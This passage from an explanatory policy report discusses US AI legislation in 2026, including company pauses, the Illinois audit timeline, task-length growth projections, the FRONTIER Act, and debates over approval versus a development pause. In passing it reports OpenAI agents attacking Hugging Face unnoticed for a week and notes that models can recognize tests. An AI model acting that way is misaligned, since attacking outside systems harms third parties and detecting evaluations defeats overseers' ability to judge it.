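But the companies chose the trigger, the length and the conditions for starting again. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which no outsider could check. Both companies had just suffered embarrassing intrusions, which made a pause easier to justify to investors and staff. A company that finds a similar problem before the public hears of it faces much less pressure to pause. Anthropic had already withdrawn its standing pledge to pause, in February. A law could keep the advantages of voluntary pauses while requiring companies to tell the government when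 and why they stop, and what has changed when they resume.

### The time that laws take

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, and its audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, almost 18 months later. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will double about 4.5 times in that period, a roughly 23-fold increase.

The result depends heavily on the four-month figure, which is close to several recent estimates, including Anthropic's and the AISI's for cybersecurity. The table starts from METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and counts a working week as 40 hours.

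| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | 22.6 times | 256 hours, or about six weeks |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate from February) | 3.8 | 14 times | About 160 hours, or four weeks |
| 7 months (METR's long-run trend from 2019 to 2025) | 2.6 | 6 times | 67 hours, or less than two weeks |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues for another year and a half. A shortage of computing power could slow it, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. The starting point is also uncertain by a factor of two or three. Most importantly, a model that can work 22 times as long isn't 22 times as dangerous. Some harmful acts need only a short task, and for others the obstacle may be getting laboratory equipment or another person's cooperation.

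Even in the slowest row, auditors would face models very different from those the legislators had in mind. This matters a great deal for rules that name particular tests, because the tests may be too easy by the time the rules take effect, but less for audits of a company's conduct, since an auditor can read committee minutes however capable the model is.

The FRONTIER Act would face the same delay. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the department licensed the first suitable verification organization. Even if it licensed one on the day it finished the rules, the assessments might not start until 18 months after the bill became law. Emergency powers don't need to wait for a market of private verifiers, so Congress could bring them into force at once and the rest later. It could also define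 triggers by what a model can do and leave the choice of test to officials, who can replace an outdated test without a new law.

### How far governments should go now

President Trump is among those who would keep measures voluntary. He has encouraged "self-policing" and called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson takes the milder view that Congress can't rush AI legislation (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

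The company pauses, the embedded evaluators and the White House Accord give this position some support, because developers have done more than any American law required. The voluntary approach also avoids locking early mistakes into law. But it depends on the company noticing the problem, wanting to stop and being able to afford it. OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Fable 5 directive also undermines the claim that voluntary measures keep the government out of companies' decisions.

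Sexton and Gottheimer both want the government to review models before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Sexton compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which the United States checks before they reach the public. He adds that the White House already has a veto in practice, so a law would only make its use predictable. He wants any block on a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. He concedes that agencies can be slow and that a future president could misuse the power.

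Approval would be most valuable if tests were reliable and most of the danger began at release. Neither condition holds very well now, since models can recognize tests and the worst known intrusion came from inside a company. An approval system would also need far more staff than the government has. CAISI, the federal testing center, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million a year. Review before release could still catch dangerous abilities that outsiders would misuse, which is the NSA bill's main purpose, but it would need a second check on internal use.

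Others want to stop development first. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). AP reports that a new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s to halt all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that Congress works slowly and that a pause would give it enough time to write good laws. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though they may not all support a halt.

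The timing calculation is the best argument for a pause, because only a pause would slow AI development enough for the law to keep up. A pause is also the right choice for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely and that no current test can rule it out. The main objection is that an American pause wouldn't bind developers in China or elsewhere. Officials would also have to verify that nobody was secretly training a model, which would take records of computing use that no state law now requires. Unusually, the Sanders bill would end its pause when an agency exists rather than when someone has shown that the models are safe, so the new agency would have to be ready to regulate on its first day.

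A fourth group sees disclosure, reporting and testing as a way to build the capacity for any of these policies. Approval needs examiners who can judge a model, and a pause needs inspectors who know where the large training runs take place. Both need companies that keep proper records. These first steps also have unusually broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's readers in September that both large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure and third-party audits.

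This argument is persuasive about skills and records, since governments can't hire and train experts in the middle of an emergency. But experience with reports doesn't give officials the power to stop anything. California has received disclosures since January 2026 and still can't order a developer to pause, whatever they contain. The capacity argument therefore works only if legislators grant emergency powers before they expect them to be needed. Developers could object that officials will be tempted to use such powers too soon. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, short time limits and required reviews are a reasonable answer, and they would burden companies very little in years without an emergency.
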